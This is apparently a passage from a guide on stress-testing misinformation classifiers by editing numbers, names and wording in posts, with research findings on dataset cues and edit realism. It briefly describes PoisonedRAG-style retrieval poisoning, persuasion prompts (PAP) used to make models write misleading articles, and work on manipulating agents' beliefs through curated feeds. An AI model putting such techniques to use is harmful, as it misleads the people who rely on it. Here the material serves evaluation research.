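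Thibault and colleagues ran a broad version of this check. They took the 40 most frequent words in each data set, leaving out words such as "the", and trained a random forest on them, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Guessing gives a macro F1 of about 50%. The forest scored 82.2% on IFND, a set of Indian news claims, 77.1% on MM-COVID and 66.8% on TruthSeeker2023. It scored 91.8% on the Reuters corpus that Verma audited.

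Verma obtained an F1 of 1.000 on that corpus with a model given only each article's "subject" field and none of its text, because no subject occurs under both labels. Verma also shuffled the labels at random and reran the whole procedure. The result was no better than chance, which rules out a programming error as the source of the high scores. Anyone who builds a cue-only model should run the same check, because a leak in the code can raise the score just as a strong cue does.

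Low scores are less informative than high ones. On LIAR, a dataset of political statements from PolitiFact, predictions from the 40 words were worse than guessing, but rarer words or the style of a whole sentence could still contain a cue. A high score shows that a classifier could learn the cue, but it doesn't show that a particular classifier relies on it.

Thibault and colleagues asked eight people whether claims from 29 data sets contained enough information to be checked. All eight found that at least half the claims could not be assessed without searching for evidence. For example, "The senator said the earth is flat" does not identify the senator. A text-only classifier that does well on claims like these is probably using surface cues.

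Some strong cues are poor candidates for editing. A news agency's house style runs through the entire article, so a small edit can't remove it. The subject field is not part of the text. An exact figure in a true post is much easier to remove.

### Splitting by event or date

Unlike the methods so far, splitting the data so that the training and test posts concern different events can reveal a problem before the tester suspects a particular word. If accuracy falls sharply with this split, the classifier was probably using something tied to the events.

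The best-known demonstration is Wu and Hooi's (2022) *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, which examined Twitter15, Twitter16 and a balanced sample of Pheme. Researchers usually build such collections by picking an event that fact-checkers have covered and searching for tweets with its keywords. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, every tweet about an event also gets the same label. The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 tweets about it are labeled "true", and 78 contain the words "paul walker". A random split puts some of these tweets in the training set and others in the test set, and some of the tweets are word-for-word copies.

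Wu and Hooi tested eight models on random splits, then again with different events in the training and test sets. The four labels are roughly equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Data set | Best accuracy, random split | Best accuracy, separate events |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 89.2% | 42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 90.2% | 44.3% |
| Pheme | 69.2% | 43.4% |

The drop is more than 40 points on the first two collections and more than 20 on Pheme, where annotators labelled each post separately. Surface cues account for only part of the drop. A classifier that has learned from other tweets that Paul Walker died is right to label another report of his death true, and the new split removes that knowledge too. But a tweet claiming that he survived would also contain his name, so changing "died" to "survived" would show whether a classifier had learned the fact or only the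 name.

Combining several sources can create another kind of cue. In Twitter16, one source contributed only true posts, which spread quickly and drew relatively few replies and reposts. Wu and Hooi trained a random forest on just two numbers, the count of these interactions and the time they spanned. With separate events, it scored 55.6% on Twitter16, higher than any of the eight models. On Pheme, which has a single source, it scored 26.9%, about the same as guessing.

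Their own remedy is open to a similar objection. It adds a summary of each publisher's other posts and improves on the best earlier model by about 19 points on Twitter15 and 21 on Twitter16. They observe that for most publishers in Twitter15, nearly all posts have the same label. Knowing the publisher therefore helps predict the label, but it doesn't establish whether a claim is true, so the improvement may come partly from replacing one surface cue with another.

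If a collector gathered true and false posts at different times, their dates can reveal the label even when the events differ. Thibault and colleagues tested this using the first three digits of a tweet's ID, which depend on when it was posted. A model given only these digits scored 95.9% on Twitter16 and 85.6% on Twitter15. But on CoAID and FakeCovid, two collections about the pandemic, dates predicted the label no better than guessing. Most of the data sets in their survey had no dates to test.

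A text-only classifier can infer when a post was written from its topics, even without the date. The natural check is to train on older posts and test on newer ones. This catches names whose association with the label changed, such as Donald Trump, but misses cues that stay the same. When Verma split the Reuters corpus by date, average precision (how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones) fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964, with the publishers' house styles unchanged. Average precision fell to 0.9475 when the training and test articles came from different subject categories.

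F1 overstated the second drop. It fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067, largely because the share of fake articles in the test set had also fallen from 46% to 12%. Once Verma made the shares equal again, F1 was 0.9427. Testers who compare splits should keep the mix of labels the same, or they may blame a cue for a drop that comes mostly from the change in mix.

Evidence-based verifiers have their own problem with dates, because their evidence may be newer than the claim. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, recovered publication dates for the evidence in AVeriTeC, a set of real claims with answers drawn from web pages. Of the evidence with a reliable date, 18.8% had appeared after the claim. A language model scored 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the evidence that was verifiably available at the time. Lu and Setiawan attribute about half of that difference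 to hindsight and the rest to having less evidence. On a second data set, which had little late evidence, the difference was negligible.

### Language models without a training set to inspect

Many current systems ask a large language model for a verdict without training it on labelled posts. Such a model has had no chance to learn that "Biden" is associated with the label "false" in TruthSeeker2023, so that data set's odds ratios are of little use in predicting how it will behave. Thibault and colleagues found that GPT-4, without web search, scored only 55.8% on Twitter16, where predictions from the date alone had scored 95.9%. The lower score is probably a more accurate measure of how well a system can detect misinformation.

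Names can still matter to these models, because a model may use them to recall what it read about the event. Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then replaced the names with placeholders and asked again. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%. But the share of true claims that the model recognised as true fell from 42.1% to 13.1%, while it rejected more of the false ones. Most of the claims were false, so the two changes nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy. A control model that could not have memorised the outcomes changed in the opposite direction, which supports the view that Qwen was relying on memory.

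This is different from the bias that Zhu and colleagues studied. A model that has learned that Russia developed a COVID-19 vaccine is using a fact, even if it has not checked any evidence. Masking can also damage the claim. Here the software misclassified "COVID-19" as a person, so the masked claim became that some country had developed a vaccine to fight somebody, and the model's probability of "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00. "A large country has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" would hide the country's name and still be a sensible, true sentence.

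## Producing the edited posts

Once the tester has chosen a cue and decided on the expected labels, someone has to write the variants, usually hundreds of them. A script can make most changes to numbers and names, but scripts make mistakes. A badly edited post, like the masked vaccine claim in Lu and Setiawan's study, can make it look as if the classifier failed.

### From a post to a variant

1. Select posts whose truth turns on one detail that a source can settle. The Kerala post is suitable because the state's bulletin gives the count.
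2. Mark the numbers and names. A free program called spaCy does this and gives each one a type, such as place, date, percentage or sum of money. Correct its mistakes by hand.
3. Choose the type of edit and write down the label the variant should get.
4. Draw the replacement at random from a list or range fixed in advance.
5. Repair anything the replacement has broken, such as a plural, a unit, a total, a pronoun or a hashtag.
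6. Check the finished variant against the source and confirm the expected label.
7. Record what changed, and link the variant to its original.

Selecting only posts that can be edited makes the sample less representative. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) altered test sentences by inverting a word, changing a number or replacing one thing with another, and left out any sentence that these edits did not fit. Results from such a sample apply only to editable posts, so the tester should report how many posts were dropped and why.

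One draw per post can also mislead. *What's in a Name?* (2020) replaced the names in several language test sets with others of the same type, repeated this 50 times, and compared the draws on which a model did best and worst. A wide gap between the two means the result depends heavily on which names were drawn. The extremes of 50 draws exaggerate the variation a tester would normally see, but three or four draws per post take little work and give some idea of the spread.

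For one variant of the Kerala post, the record might list the change from "1,204" to "4,204", the change in expected label from "true" to "false", and who checked this against which bulletin. Nobody can compute a flip rate without the link to the original. The link also helps anyone who later trains a model on the variants. Aarnes and Setty did this in their 2026 study and kept every variant in the same portion of the data as its original, so that no model was trained on one version of a claim and tested on another.

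### Changing a number

Aarnes and Setty defined six kinds of numerical edit for *NumPert*, which they built from QuanTemp, a collection of real numerical claims paired with evidence. The table shows each edit applied to the Kerala post, except the last, which works only on percentages. The final column gives how many of the 260 true claims could be edited that way and passed a manual check.

| Edit | Version that stays true | Version that becomes false | Usable true claims |
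|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration (digits to words) | one thousand two hundred and four | one thousand three hundred and twenty-four | 213 |
| Approximation | about 1,200 | about 1,800 | 170 |
| Range | between 1,084 and 1,324 | between 1,500 and 1,800 | 188 |
| Random replacement | none | 7,318 | 213 |
| Masking | none | ##### | 213 |
| Negative number | none | -4% for 4% | 51 |

The script adds 10% to the figure for a false numeral. For a false approximation, it changes the figure by at least 40% and then rounds it. The rounding depends on the type of number. For example, dates are rounded to the nearest decade and decimals below 10 to the nearest half. A true range runs from 10% below the figure to 10% above it, or one place either side for an ordinal such as "fifth". A false range excludes the figure. Random replacement keeps the number of digits the same.

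The examples in the paper do not always follow these settings. One changes "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent", although a margin of 10% either way would give 22.5 to 27.5. Another changes "1,025 dollars" to a false "about 1200 dollars", an increase of 17%, although the script's minimum increase is 40%. The code is therefore a better guide than the examples for repeating the test.

Randomly replacing the figure worked for 213 of 260 true claims, so a tester who wants 500 such edits needs about 610 true claims. Getting 500 negative percentages would take about 2,550. These yields come from favourable conditions, because every claim in QuanTemp is about a number. Yields for the same edit can also vary between studies. In their 2026 study, Aarnes and Setty started with 264 true claims from the same collection and got only 139 usable approximations, although the other yields hardly changed.

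The edits were designed to test whether a model can compare a claim with evidence, so anyone testing a text-only classifier should choose among them carefully. If the suspected cue is an exact figure in digits, random replacement is a good fact-changing edit because it makes the post false but keeps such a figure. The false numeral edit spells the number out and the false approximation edit makes it inexact, so each changes the cue along with the fact. The true versions of these two edits are more useful here because they change the cue but leave the post true. Writing 1,204 as "one thousand two hundred and four" removes the digits, and writing it as "about 1,200" removes the precision.

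Negative numbers seem the least useful. Few people write that unemployment was "-4%", and several of the models in *NumPert* treated the minus sign as a stray hyphen, which a human reader might well do too.

### How large a change to make

An edit can be too small to make a claim meaningfully false. The $330,000 claim from *NumPert* was that some states were getting far more federal money per COVID-19 case than New York, the hardest-hit state. Raising both states' figures by 10% left that contrast just as strong, so the verdict from the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that the edited claim was "essentially true, even with minor discrepancies" seems reasonable.

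The new figure should at least fall outside the rounding in the post and the range that good sources report. If the state's bulletin lists 1,204 and a national dashboard lists 1,198, then 1,198 is a poor choice for a false variant. If the change is very large, however, a reader can reject the figure without looking anything up. A sensible compromise is to give each post several replacements, perhaps 1,324, 2,408 and 4,204, and report the results separately for each size of change.

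Figures that depend on one another are harder to edit. Suppose a post reads, "Kerala reported 1,204 new cases, up 10% from 1,094 the day before." If the script changes only 1,204 to 4,204, the post contradicts itself, and a classifier could reject it by checking the arithmetic. The tester can also change the percentage to 284%, but the variant then differs from the original in two places. The same problem arises with shares that must add up to 100% and with totals that appear beside their parts. Choosing a post with a single figure is usually easier.

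Changing a word can also make a text contradict its own numbers. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote financial news for a test set called RFC-BENCH. A bank had raised its price target for 3M from $164 to $170, and the model wrote that the bank "lowered" it from $164 to $170. In a similar report about Pfizer, the model avoided the contradiction by replacing a rise from $32 to $33 with a cut from $32 to $31. Reviewers excluded that version too, because it had altered the figures. Swapping the two numbers would have solved both problems, because "lowered from $170 to $164" reverses the direction, makes sense and adds no new figure.

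### Changing a name or a place

The simplest method is to replace a name with a random one of the same type. *ManiTweet* (2023) describes this for tweets about news articles, with people, places and events as the types. In its example, "Prime Minister Johnson" replaces "President Smith". Both are people, but they hold different offices, so a tweet that later mentions the president's veto would no longer make sense.

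Matching more properties reduces such clashes. In *Multimodal Analytics for Real-world News using Measures of Cross-modal Entity Consistency*, Müller-Budack, Theiner and colleagues (2020) made the TamperedNews collection by editing the names in 72,561 news articles, to test whether software could detect that a photograph no longer matched its article. Besides random replacements, they made three sets in which the new person had the same gender, the same citizenship or both. A new place had to belong to the same class as the old one, such as city or country, and lie within a set distance of it. A new event had to be of the same kind, such as another natural disaster. If no candidate met all the conditions, they took one that met as many as possible. These rules would work equally well for text alone.

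By these rules, a good replacement for Kerala would be another nearby part of India, such as Karnataka. For posts that report counts, the tester should also match population. Lakshadweep, a group of islands off Kerala's coast, would not work because it has about 65,000 residents, and 1,204 new cases would mean that nearly 2% of them had tested positive in a day.

Fame is another property to match, because a well-known name is more likely to have appeared often under one label. In *Automatic Detection of Entity-Manipulated Text using Factual Knowledge* (2022), researchers drew replacements from the 5,000 most frequent names, the 5,000 least frequent, or the suggestions of the language model GPT-2. A random draw might replace the investment firm Relay Ventures with Salesforce, whereas GPT-2 suggested Samsung, which fitted better because the article also named other device makers. The researchers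 replaced every occurrence of a chosen name. Any script should do the same, because a mismatch such as "Karnataka" in the text and "#Kerala" in the hashtag would reveal the edit.

Organisations are harder to match than people. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (2020) replaced the names in news texts with Indian or Vietnamese ones. The researchers had to sort the organisations into subcategories by hand, and they left bodies such as the United Nations alone because no country has its own equivalent. Place names also need care. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) reports that models answering questions about a passage had more trouble with renamed places than with renamed people or organisations, so changed place names may disturb a classifier even when they have nothing to do with its training labels.

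The more closely the replacement resembles the original, the greater the risk that the variant is true by accident. If a post says that Kerala reported 1,204 cases on 14 July, Karnataka is very unlikely to have reported exactly the same number. But if the post says that Kerala reported no deaths that day, the same may well be true of half the states in India, so the tester has to check.

Replacing a name with an alias keeps the post true. "Keralam" is the Malayalam name for Kerala, so swapping it in tests whether the classifier depends on the familiar spelling. If the tester uses an invented name such as "Tovara" instead, they can no longer use the real bulletin to check whether the post is true. Fictional names are therefore more useful for testing an evidence-based verifier, where the tester can change the name in both the claim and the evidence and keep the relation between them the same.

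### Fictional names in rumour threads

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger renaming exercises. The researchers used language models to arrange truthful statements into feeds of short posts that suggested a rumour, then asked other models whether the feed supported it. Their material came from Pheme, the collection of Twitter rumours, and concerned well-known events such as the 2014 Sydney café siege. A model might remember these events, so the researchers wanted a version it would not recognise.

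They made 8,738 substitutions across 158 rumours and 80 other claims. They gave each person, place, institution, organisation and hashtag a fictional counterpart and used it throughout. They kept words for religions and ethnic groups where a claim's meaning depended on them, and left the timestamps, identifiers and labels unchanged. Then they had the feeds rewritten from the renamed material.

Renaming made the events harder to recognise, as intended. When GPT-4.1-mini saw only the claim, it recognised the event in 44.5% of cases with the real names and 5.5% with the fictional ones. The models that read the new feeds also accepted far fewer rumours. That drop could have come from the loss of familiar names or from changes in wording, because the new feeds differed from the old ones in both. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues took finished feeds and swapped only the names.

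| Share of "true" verdicts | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed written with real names | 57.2% | 60.3% | 89.0% |
| Same feed, fictional names swapped in | 57.2% | 59.1% | 87.8% |
| Feed written with fictional names | 36.9% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| Same feed, real names swapped in | 34.6% | 36.5% | 64.8% |

Swapping the names changed the verdicts by at most 2.3 points, while rewriting the feeds changed them by at least 20. A tester who compared only the first and third rows would have attributed the effect to the names, when it came almost entirely from the rewriting. This is a strong argument for replacing the names and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

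Names may still matter in other settings. The researchers had told the models to judge by the feed. When they removed the feed and asked the models to judge the claim from general knowledge, Llama's average probability of "true" was 0.229 with real names and 0.161 with fictional ones, and the other two models also gave lower probabilities to the fictional versions. A text-only classifier has no evidence to read, so it is closer to this second setting.

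### Changing the wording

Some changes of wording reverse the truth of a post and others leave it alone.

| Edit to a true post | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add a negation | "Kerala did not report 1,204 new cases" | Becomes false |
| Swap subject and object | "Karnataka lent doctors to Kerala" for "Kerala lent doctors to Karnataka" | Becomes false, unless both happened |
| Add a hedge | "Kerala reportedly had 1,204 new cases" | Stays true |
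| Remove a hedge | "The policy will cut profits" for "The policy may cut profits" | May become false |
| Add an intensifier | "Kerala reported a shocking 1,204 new cases" | Stays true |

Unlike a number edit, negation can make a false post true without anyone having to find the right figure. For example, "5G masts did not give 1,204 people in Kerala COVID-19" is true. The negation must deny the whole claim, however. If a false post says that every district reported new cases, "not every district reported new cases" must be true, but "no district reported new cases" may also be false. Negation also adds a cue of its own, because fact-checkers often write "did not" and a classifier may have learned to associate the phrase with one label.

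Swapping subject and object adds no new words, so a classifier that only counts single words must give both versions the same label. The swap therefore shows that such a classifier ignores who did what. The edit needs a verb for which the order of subject and object matters. "Kerala borders Karnataka", for example, is still true after the swap. The original Kerala post can't be edited this way because it has no second party to swap.

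Adding a hedge is safer than removing one, because a true claim is still true with "reportedly" in front of it, even if it sounds oddly cautious. Hedging a false claim is a bad idea, though, because people will disagree about whether "5G masts may cause COVID-19" is false or only unfounded. Removing a hedge matters most in reports of what someone said. If an analyst warned that profits may fall, a post that says the analyst expects them to fall misreports the warning, even if profits later do fall.

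Intensifiers that express only a feeling are usually harmless, but "record" in "a record 1,204 new cases" is a factual claim that anyone can check. The line between tone and fact is not always so clear. In one item that Jiang and colleagues excluded from their main set, a broker had trimmed its price target for Zoetis from $200 to $190. The rewritten version used the word "slashed", which is arguably only a change in tone, but it also added the claim that the cut raised "serious doubts" about the company's future.

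### Scripts, people and language models as editors

A script is usually the best way to change numbers and names. It makes the same change every time, leaves the rest of the post alone and costs almost nothing to run, but it can't detect when a sentence no longer makes sense. People are better at that, and the crowd workers employed by Kaushik and colleagues and the experts in Gardner and colleagues' study could also change meaning in ways that no simple rule would, but people are slow. Language models are fast and write fluently, but they tend to change more than they were asked to.

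To build RFC-BENCH, Jiang and colleagues started with the titles and summaries of 1,404 Yahoo Finance articles published between April and December 2025. Keyword rules and GPT-4.1 sorted these into four categories by the kind of change that suited them, and GPT-4.1 then rewrote each one using a prompt for its category. Directional flipping reverses the outlook, so a share that rose by 5% falls by 5%. Numerical perturbation changes the figures but keeps their direction, for example by raising revenue growth from 8% to 28%. Sentiment amplification strengthens the tone, and causal distortion replaces the stated reason for an event.

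Experts collected good and bad rewrites and used them to improve the prompts and to set limits on the length of a rewrite relative to the original. A program sent back any rewrite outside these limits. For sentiment, another model, FinBERT, checked that good news had not turned into bad. One financial analyst then reviewed all the rewrites and corrected or removed the faulty ones, and a second expert checked a sample of 10% or 15% from each category. If fewer than 80% of the sample had passed, the whole set would have gone back to the analyst. Finally, two trained annotators independently judged every item, and the experts settled any disagreement or dropped the item.

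| Category | Allowed length (original = 1) | Passed the second expert's check | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional flipping | 0.90–1.15 | 53 of 55 | 532 of 557 (95.5%) |
| Numerical perturbation | 0.85–1.25 | 74 of 77 | 703 of 775 (90.7%) |
| Sentiment amplification | 0.90–1.30 | 38 of 47 | 253 of 315 (80.3%) |
| Causal distortion | 0.90–1.30 | 55 of 59 | 338 of 395 (85.6%) |

The last column makes GPT-4.1 look better than it was, because the count starts after the analyst had corrected or removed the worst rewrites. Even so, one in eleven numerical items and one in five sentiment items were excluded. The length limits can't have helped much. For a text of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), the numerical limit allows a rewrite of 26 to 37 tokens, which leaves room for a made-up claim. In one excluded item about a maker of car chargers, the model changed the revenue figure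 as instructed but also added that the company was among the "22 Best EV Stocks to Buy".

Some errors got past every check. In an item that Jiang and colleagues use to illustrate a model's mistake, the original says that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia were up more than 1,200% over three years. The flipped version says they were "down more than 1,200%", which is impossible, since a share can't lose more than all of its value. The guidelines required reviewers to reject financial contradictions.

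A deeper problem with the labels is that the reviewers checked whether each rewrite followed the rules of its category, and a rewrite can do that without being false. Share prices often move for several reasons at once, so a plausible substitute for the stated cause may also be true. The prompt for sentiment amplification even forbids any change to the facts, yet the result still counts as misinformation. That may be reasonable for a study of misleading financial news, but in a test of whether a classifier responds to truth, a rewrite that changes only the tone is a cue-changing edit, and its expected label is "true".

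The prompt for the numerical category requires the model to alter every figure except dates and the like, so a paragraph with six figures comes back with six changes. If a classifier's verdict changes, the tester can't tell which figure was responsible. A tester who uses a language model should therefore ask for one change at a time and have a script compare the two versions word by word. A person should then review any difference outside the intended phrase and decide whether it was a necessary repair.

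## Checking that the edited posts resemble real ones

A variant can have the right label and still be a poor test if it doesn't resemble the posts the classifier will see in use. Suppose a careless script turns the Kerala post into "Kerala reported 4204 new COVID-19 case on 14 July". A text-only classifier trained on health agencies' tweets has seen few true posts missing a comma and a plural, so it may well label this one "false". Because that is the expected label, the tester would conclude that the classifier can tell a wrong count from a right one, when it was only responding to bad grammar.

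Unrealistic edits can also make a model look worse than it is. Hardly anyone posts masked or negative case counts, so a verifier that makes mistakes on them may still do well on real posts.

### Odd wording, impossible facts and a lopsided mix

The most obvious way an edited post can differ from a real one is that it reads unnaturally. A good precaution is to make the control edits with the same script as the fact-changing ones, so that both are equally clumsy.

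An edited post can be fluent and still state an implausible fact. A classifier that rejects "A village in Kerala reported four million new COVID-19 cases" might still miss a post that claims 60 cases in a village that had 40.

A set of variants can also be unrealistic when every single one of them is fine. Suppose a verifier correctly rejects 90% of posts with a changed number and 50% of posts with a changed place. Its overall score is

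overall = q_number × 0.9 + q_place × 0.5

where each q is that edit's share of the test set. With 80% number edits the score is 82%, and with 80% place edits it is 58%. The verifier is the same in both cases. Numbers are easy to edit by script, so test sets tend to contain many of them, whatever liars prefer. Reporting each type of edit separately avoids the problem, and anyone who later learns the real mix can redo the sum.

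### Checks, and what each can miss

In a blind rating, the tester mixes variants with untouched posts, hides which is which, and asks people whether someone could really have posted each one. The tester should ask about wording and content separately, since the four-million post would pass on wording and fail on content. The untouched posts are an essential baseline because real posts are often messy, and raters who are asked whether a text is well written will reject many of them. Each rater should see only one post from each pair, because they would spot the edit by comparing the two.

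Checking edits by hand is slow, so some researchers use a language model for part of the work. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write up to five edited versions of each claim, then used it with a different prompt to remove any that were invalid or unnatural. When people checked a sample, they found that the model had made 96.7% of the edits correctly and that every edit the filter accepted was sound. But the filter accepted only 55.67% of the sound edits. It may well have tended to discard slangier or messier ones, in which case the remaining edits are tidier than what people write.

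**Perplexity.** A language model gives each word (strictly, each token) a probability given the words before it. The perplexity of a text with N tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(w_i | w_1 … w_(i−1)) )

and a much higher value for the variant than for its original suggests that the edit has damaged the text. Because the formula averages over the text, length matters a lot. If an edit makes one token a thousand times less likely and leaves the others alone, perplexity rises by 78% in a 12-token post but by only 6% in a 120-token article. It is better to look at the tokens around the edit as well as the average.

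Perplexity can also be too low. A variant polished by a language model may be more predictable than real social media posts. And if the model used to measure perplexity was trained on the original post, that post will have an unusually low score, and every variant will look odd by comparison.

The tester can train a second classifier to tell variants from originals. If its accuracy on pairs it has not seen is no better than the 50% expected from guessing, the editing script has probably left no obvious traces. If its accuracy is much higher, the words it weights most heavily often reveal the fault, such as a missing comma in every edited number.

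When the sample is small, a detector score near 50% is weak evidence that the edited posts resemble real ones. With 200 held-out texts, guessing would often score between about 43% and 57%. The detector should also be at least as capable as the classifier under test, because a simple word counter will miss things that a neural network can pick up. A high score may be harmless, for example when the edit deletes an exact figure and the detector only has to check whether a post contains one. It is better to compare these variants with real posts that never had a figure.

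Real counts that range from a handful to many thousands tend to start with small digits. Under Benford's law, which describes many such collections, about 30% start with a 1 and another 30% with a digit from 5 to 9. If a script picks four-digit replacements uniformly at random, 11% of them start with a 1 and 56% with a digit from 5 to 9. Real posts also contain more round numbers than a random draw produces.

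The simplest remedy is to take values from other real posts, such as the counts Kerala reported on other days. The tester has to check that each new figure is plausible for its own post, for instance by looking at cases per head or the ratio of the new figure to the old. Matching the overall distribution of figures doesn't ensure this, because four million may be common in posts about countries but absurd for a village.

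When a variant fails one of these checks, reporting the result both for all the variants and for only those that passed is safer than just dropping the failed one. A tester who has already seen the classifier's answers may drop the variants with inconvenient results.

### How real misinformation changes facts

The most convincing check compares the variants with changes that people make themselves. Magomere and colleagues listed such changes for software that matches posts to existing fact-checks. Their list has people repeating a claim in capitals, misspelling it, negating it, swapping names, putting it into another dialect or having a language model rewrite it. It doesn't include changed numbers, but people may still change them, since the list covers only edits after which the same fact-check still applies.

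An edit can change whether a post is true even when the same fact-check still applies. One example changes "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study". A fact-check of the study's finding covers both versions, but the second credits the wrong university. Another example negates the false claim that COVID-19 is only as deadly as seasonal flu. The new version says that it is not as deadly as flu, which is also false. A tester who borrows these edits therefore has to work out every expected label again.

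The list is still a good source of control edits. A person might post "KERALA REPORTED 1,204 NEW COVID-19 CASES ON 14 JULY", unlike the version with "has reported". In one of the data sets that Magomere and colleagues used, capitals lowered one model's retrieval score by 35.4 points, while several models that ignore capitals lost nothing. However, this edit doesn't work as a control if capitals are a cue for "false" in the training posts.

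In copied hoaxes, people change some facts and leave the rest of the text alone. *Missing children, lost dogs and escaped snakes* (2023), an investigation by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes an appeal for a missing five-year-old called Sofia in a Doncaster Facebook group. Within days, the same page had posted almost identical appeals in more than 30 community groups, each time claiming that she had last been seen locally. In some versions Sofia was six, or the poster was her grandmother. Full Fact counted over 1,200 hoax posts of this general kind in at least 115 British communities. *SCAM Posts Push Claim About Found 2-Year-Old* (Thompson, 2024) describes posts about a toddler whom police had supposedly found, in which only the town changes.

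So swapping a place name is a realistic edit. But Sofia was not missing anywhere, so these swaps turn one false post into another. They suit an invariance test, but are much less useful for learning how people turn true posts into false ones. The closest thing to a true original in the Sofia case is the photograph, which BBC News had featured more than two years earlier in connection with two stolen dogs, and a text-only classifier does not process images.

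A hoaxer can sometimes reuse a post in a different town without editing it. Full Fact's *Hoax posts about missing boy ‘Brandon Smith’ shared across England* (2023) quotes an appeal that appeared in groups in Doncaster, Whaley Bridge and Gateshead. The quoted text names no place, so readers take the location from the group. A classifier that receives only the text could not distinguish the three posts.

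These investigations do not reliably show how common each kind of edit is in real posts. Copied wording is easy to search for, but someone who changes one figure in a health bulletin leaves no trail of near-identical posts. The hoax counts would look the same whether number changes were rare or common.

Language models now produce altered articles too. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used seven models and seven prompting methods to generate 5,880 outputs. Half of the tasks asked for a false article from scratch, and half for a misleading version of a real one. A fact-checking agent then searched the web for support for the claims in the usable articles.

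How much the articles changed varied widely by method. With PoisonedRAG, which comes from research on planting false passages in search-based systems, 82.7% of the claims in the rewritten articles were still supported, 13.6 percentage points fewer than in the source articles. With PAP, which uses persuasion to get a model to comply, only 24.9% were supported. Light rewrites like PoisonedRAG's come closest to a fact-changing edit, because most of the article stays true. PoisonedRAG's rewrites also scored 91.4 out of 100 for signs of a credible source, compared with 79.7 for articles generated from scratch with the same method.

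This supports the basic design of the fact-changing edit, which keeps the text looking credible while making a detail false. But the task allows a rewrite to alter more than one fact, and researchers requested all of these articles, so they show what models can write, not what people post. In the articles written from scratch, each model reused a small set of invented experts. A language model asked to choose replacement names might also reuse names, and a variant detector or the classifier under test could learn to recognise them.

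### Training on edited text

Another way to judge artificial edits is to train a model on them and then test it on real errors. If the two are similar, the model should perform well on the real errors too.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tried this with software that looks for factual errors in machine-written news summaries. Their main artificial errors came from a script that swapped names, numbers and pronouns, or added a negation. Detectors trained on about 50,000 such examples scored over 90% on new artificial errors. On real errors in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the best reached 76.7%. On summaries in the style of XSum, a BBC collection with one-sentence summaries, they scored between 50.9% and 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

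This seems to be because real summarisers make different mistakes. In the XSum sample, 60% of the errors added information that was not in the article. The CNN and Daily Mail summaries more often garbled an event while shortening it. One described two boys as in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there, an error that simply swapping a name or number would not produce.

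Training on 2,000 summaries that people had labelled raised the best XSum score to 78.7%. But these realistic examples were of little use for the other collection, where the best score was 55.9%. The original detectors had trained on the swaps, so some of their 90% probably reflects patterns in how the script makes swaps, and a model without that training might show a smaller gap. Even so, testing those detectors only on swaps would have given a very misleading picture of how well they work on XSum.

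The results for human edits are more mixed. Kaushik and colleagues, who had crowd workers rewrite film reviews, also had them revise pairs of sentences so that the second did or did not follow from the first. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 8,300 of these pairs, including both originals and revisions, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The model trained with revisions did no better on pairs from other kinds of text, though it did do better than a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

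The model trained with revisions did worse than either alternative on sentences with an irrelevant negation added. The revised set was also more repetitive, as expected when most of each text is copied. It had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied what happens when edits are too similar. They sorted the edits by type, trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, and tested it on the others. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edited, except the baseline set, which had no edited examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

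| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed number words | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Each model did best on the kind of edit it had trained on and worse than the unedited baseline on the rest. Training on replaced phrases, which is a broader category, transferred better to other kinds of edit.

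A little algebra shows why narrow edits can do harm. Let a text have two features that both matter, x₁ and x₂, and a label y of +1 or −1. An editor reverses the label by changing x₁ alone, so the pair contains x₂ once with y and once with −y. The average of x₂ times the label over the pair is

(x₂·y + x₂·(−y)) / 2 = 0

and x₂ now looks as useless as a surface cue. If every false variant of a Kerala post has a wrong number and none has a wrong place, a model trained on the pairs has no reason to attend to places. Joshi and He prove, for a simple linear model, that this can leave it worse off than no edits at all. With the size of the training set fixed, adding more types of edit improved accuracy on other kinds of text.

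A model's score on one type of edit is a poor guide to its score on another, so the mix of edits in a test matters. A test made only of number changes can't represent false posts in general.

There is contrary evidence from tasks closer to social media. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) replaced part of the training data with human edits without changing its size. The edits made up half of the data for sentiment and hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The table shows BERT's macro F1.

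| Task | Familiar data, no edits | Familiar data, with edits | New data, no edits | New data, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
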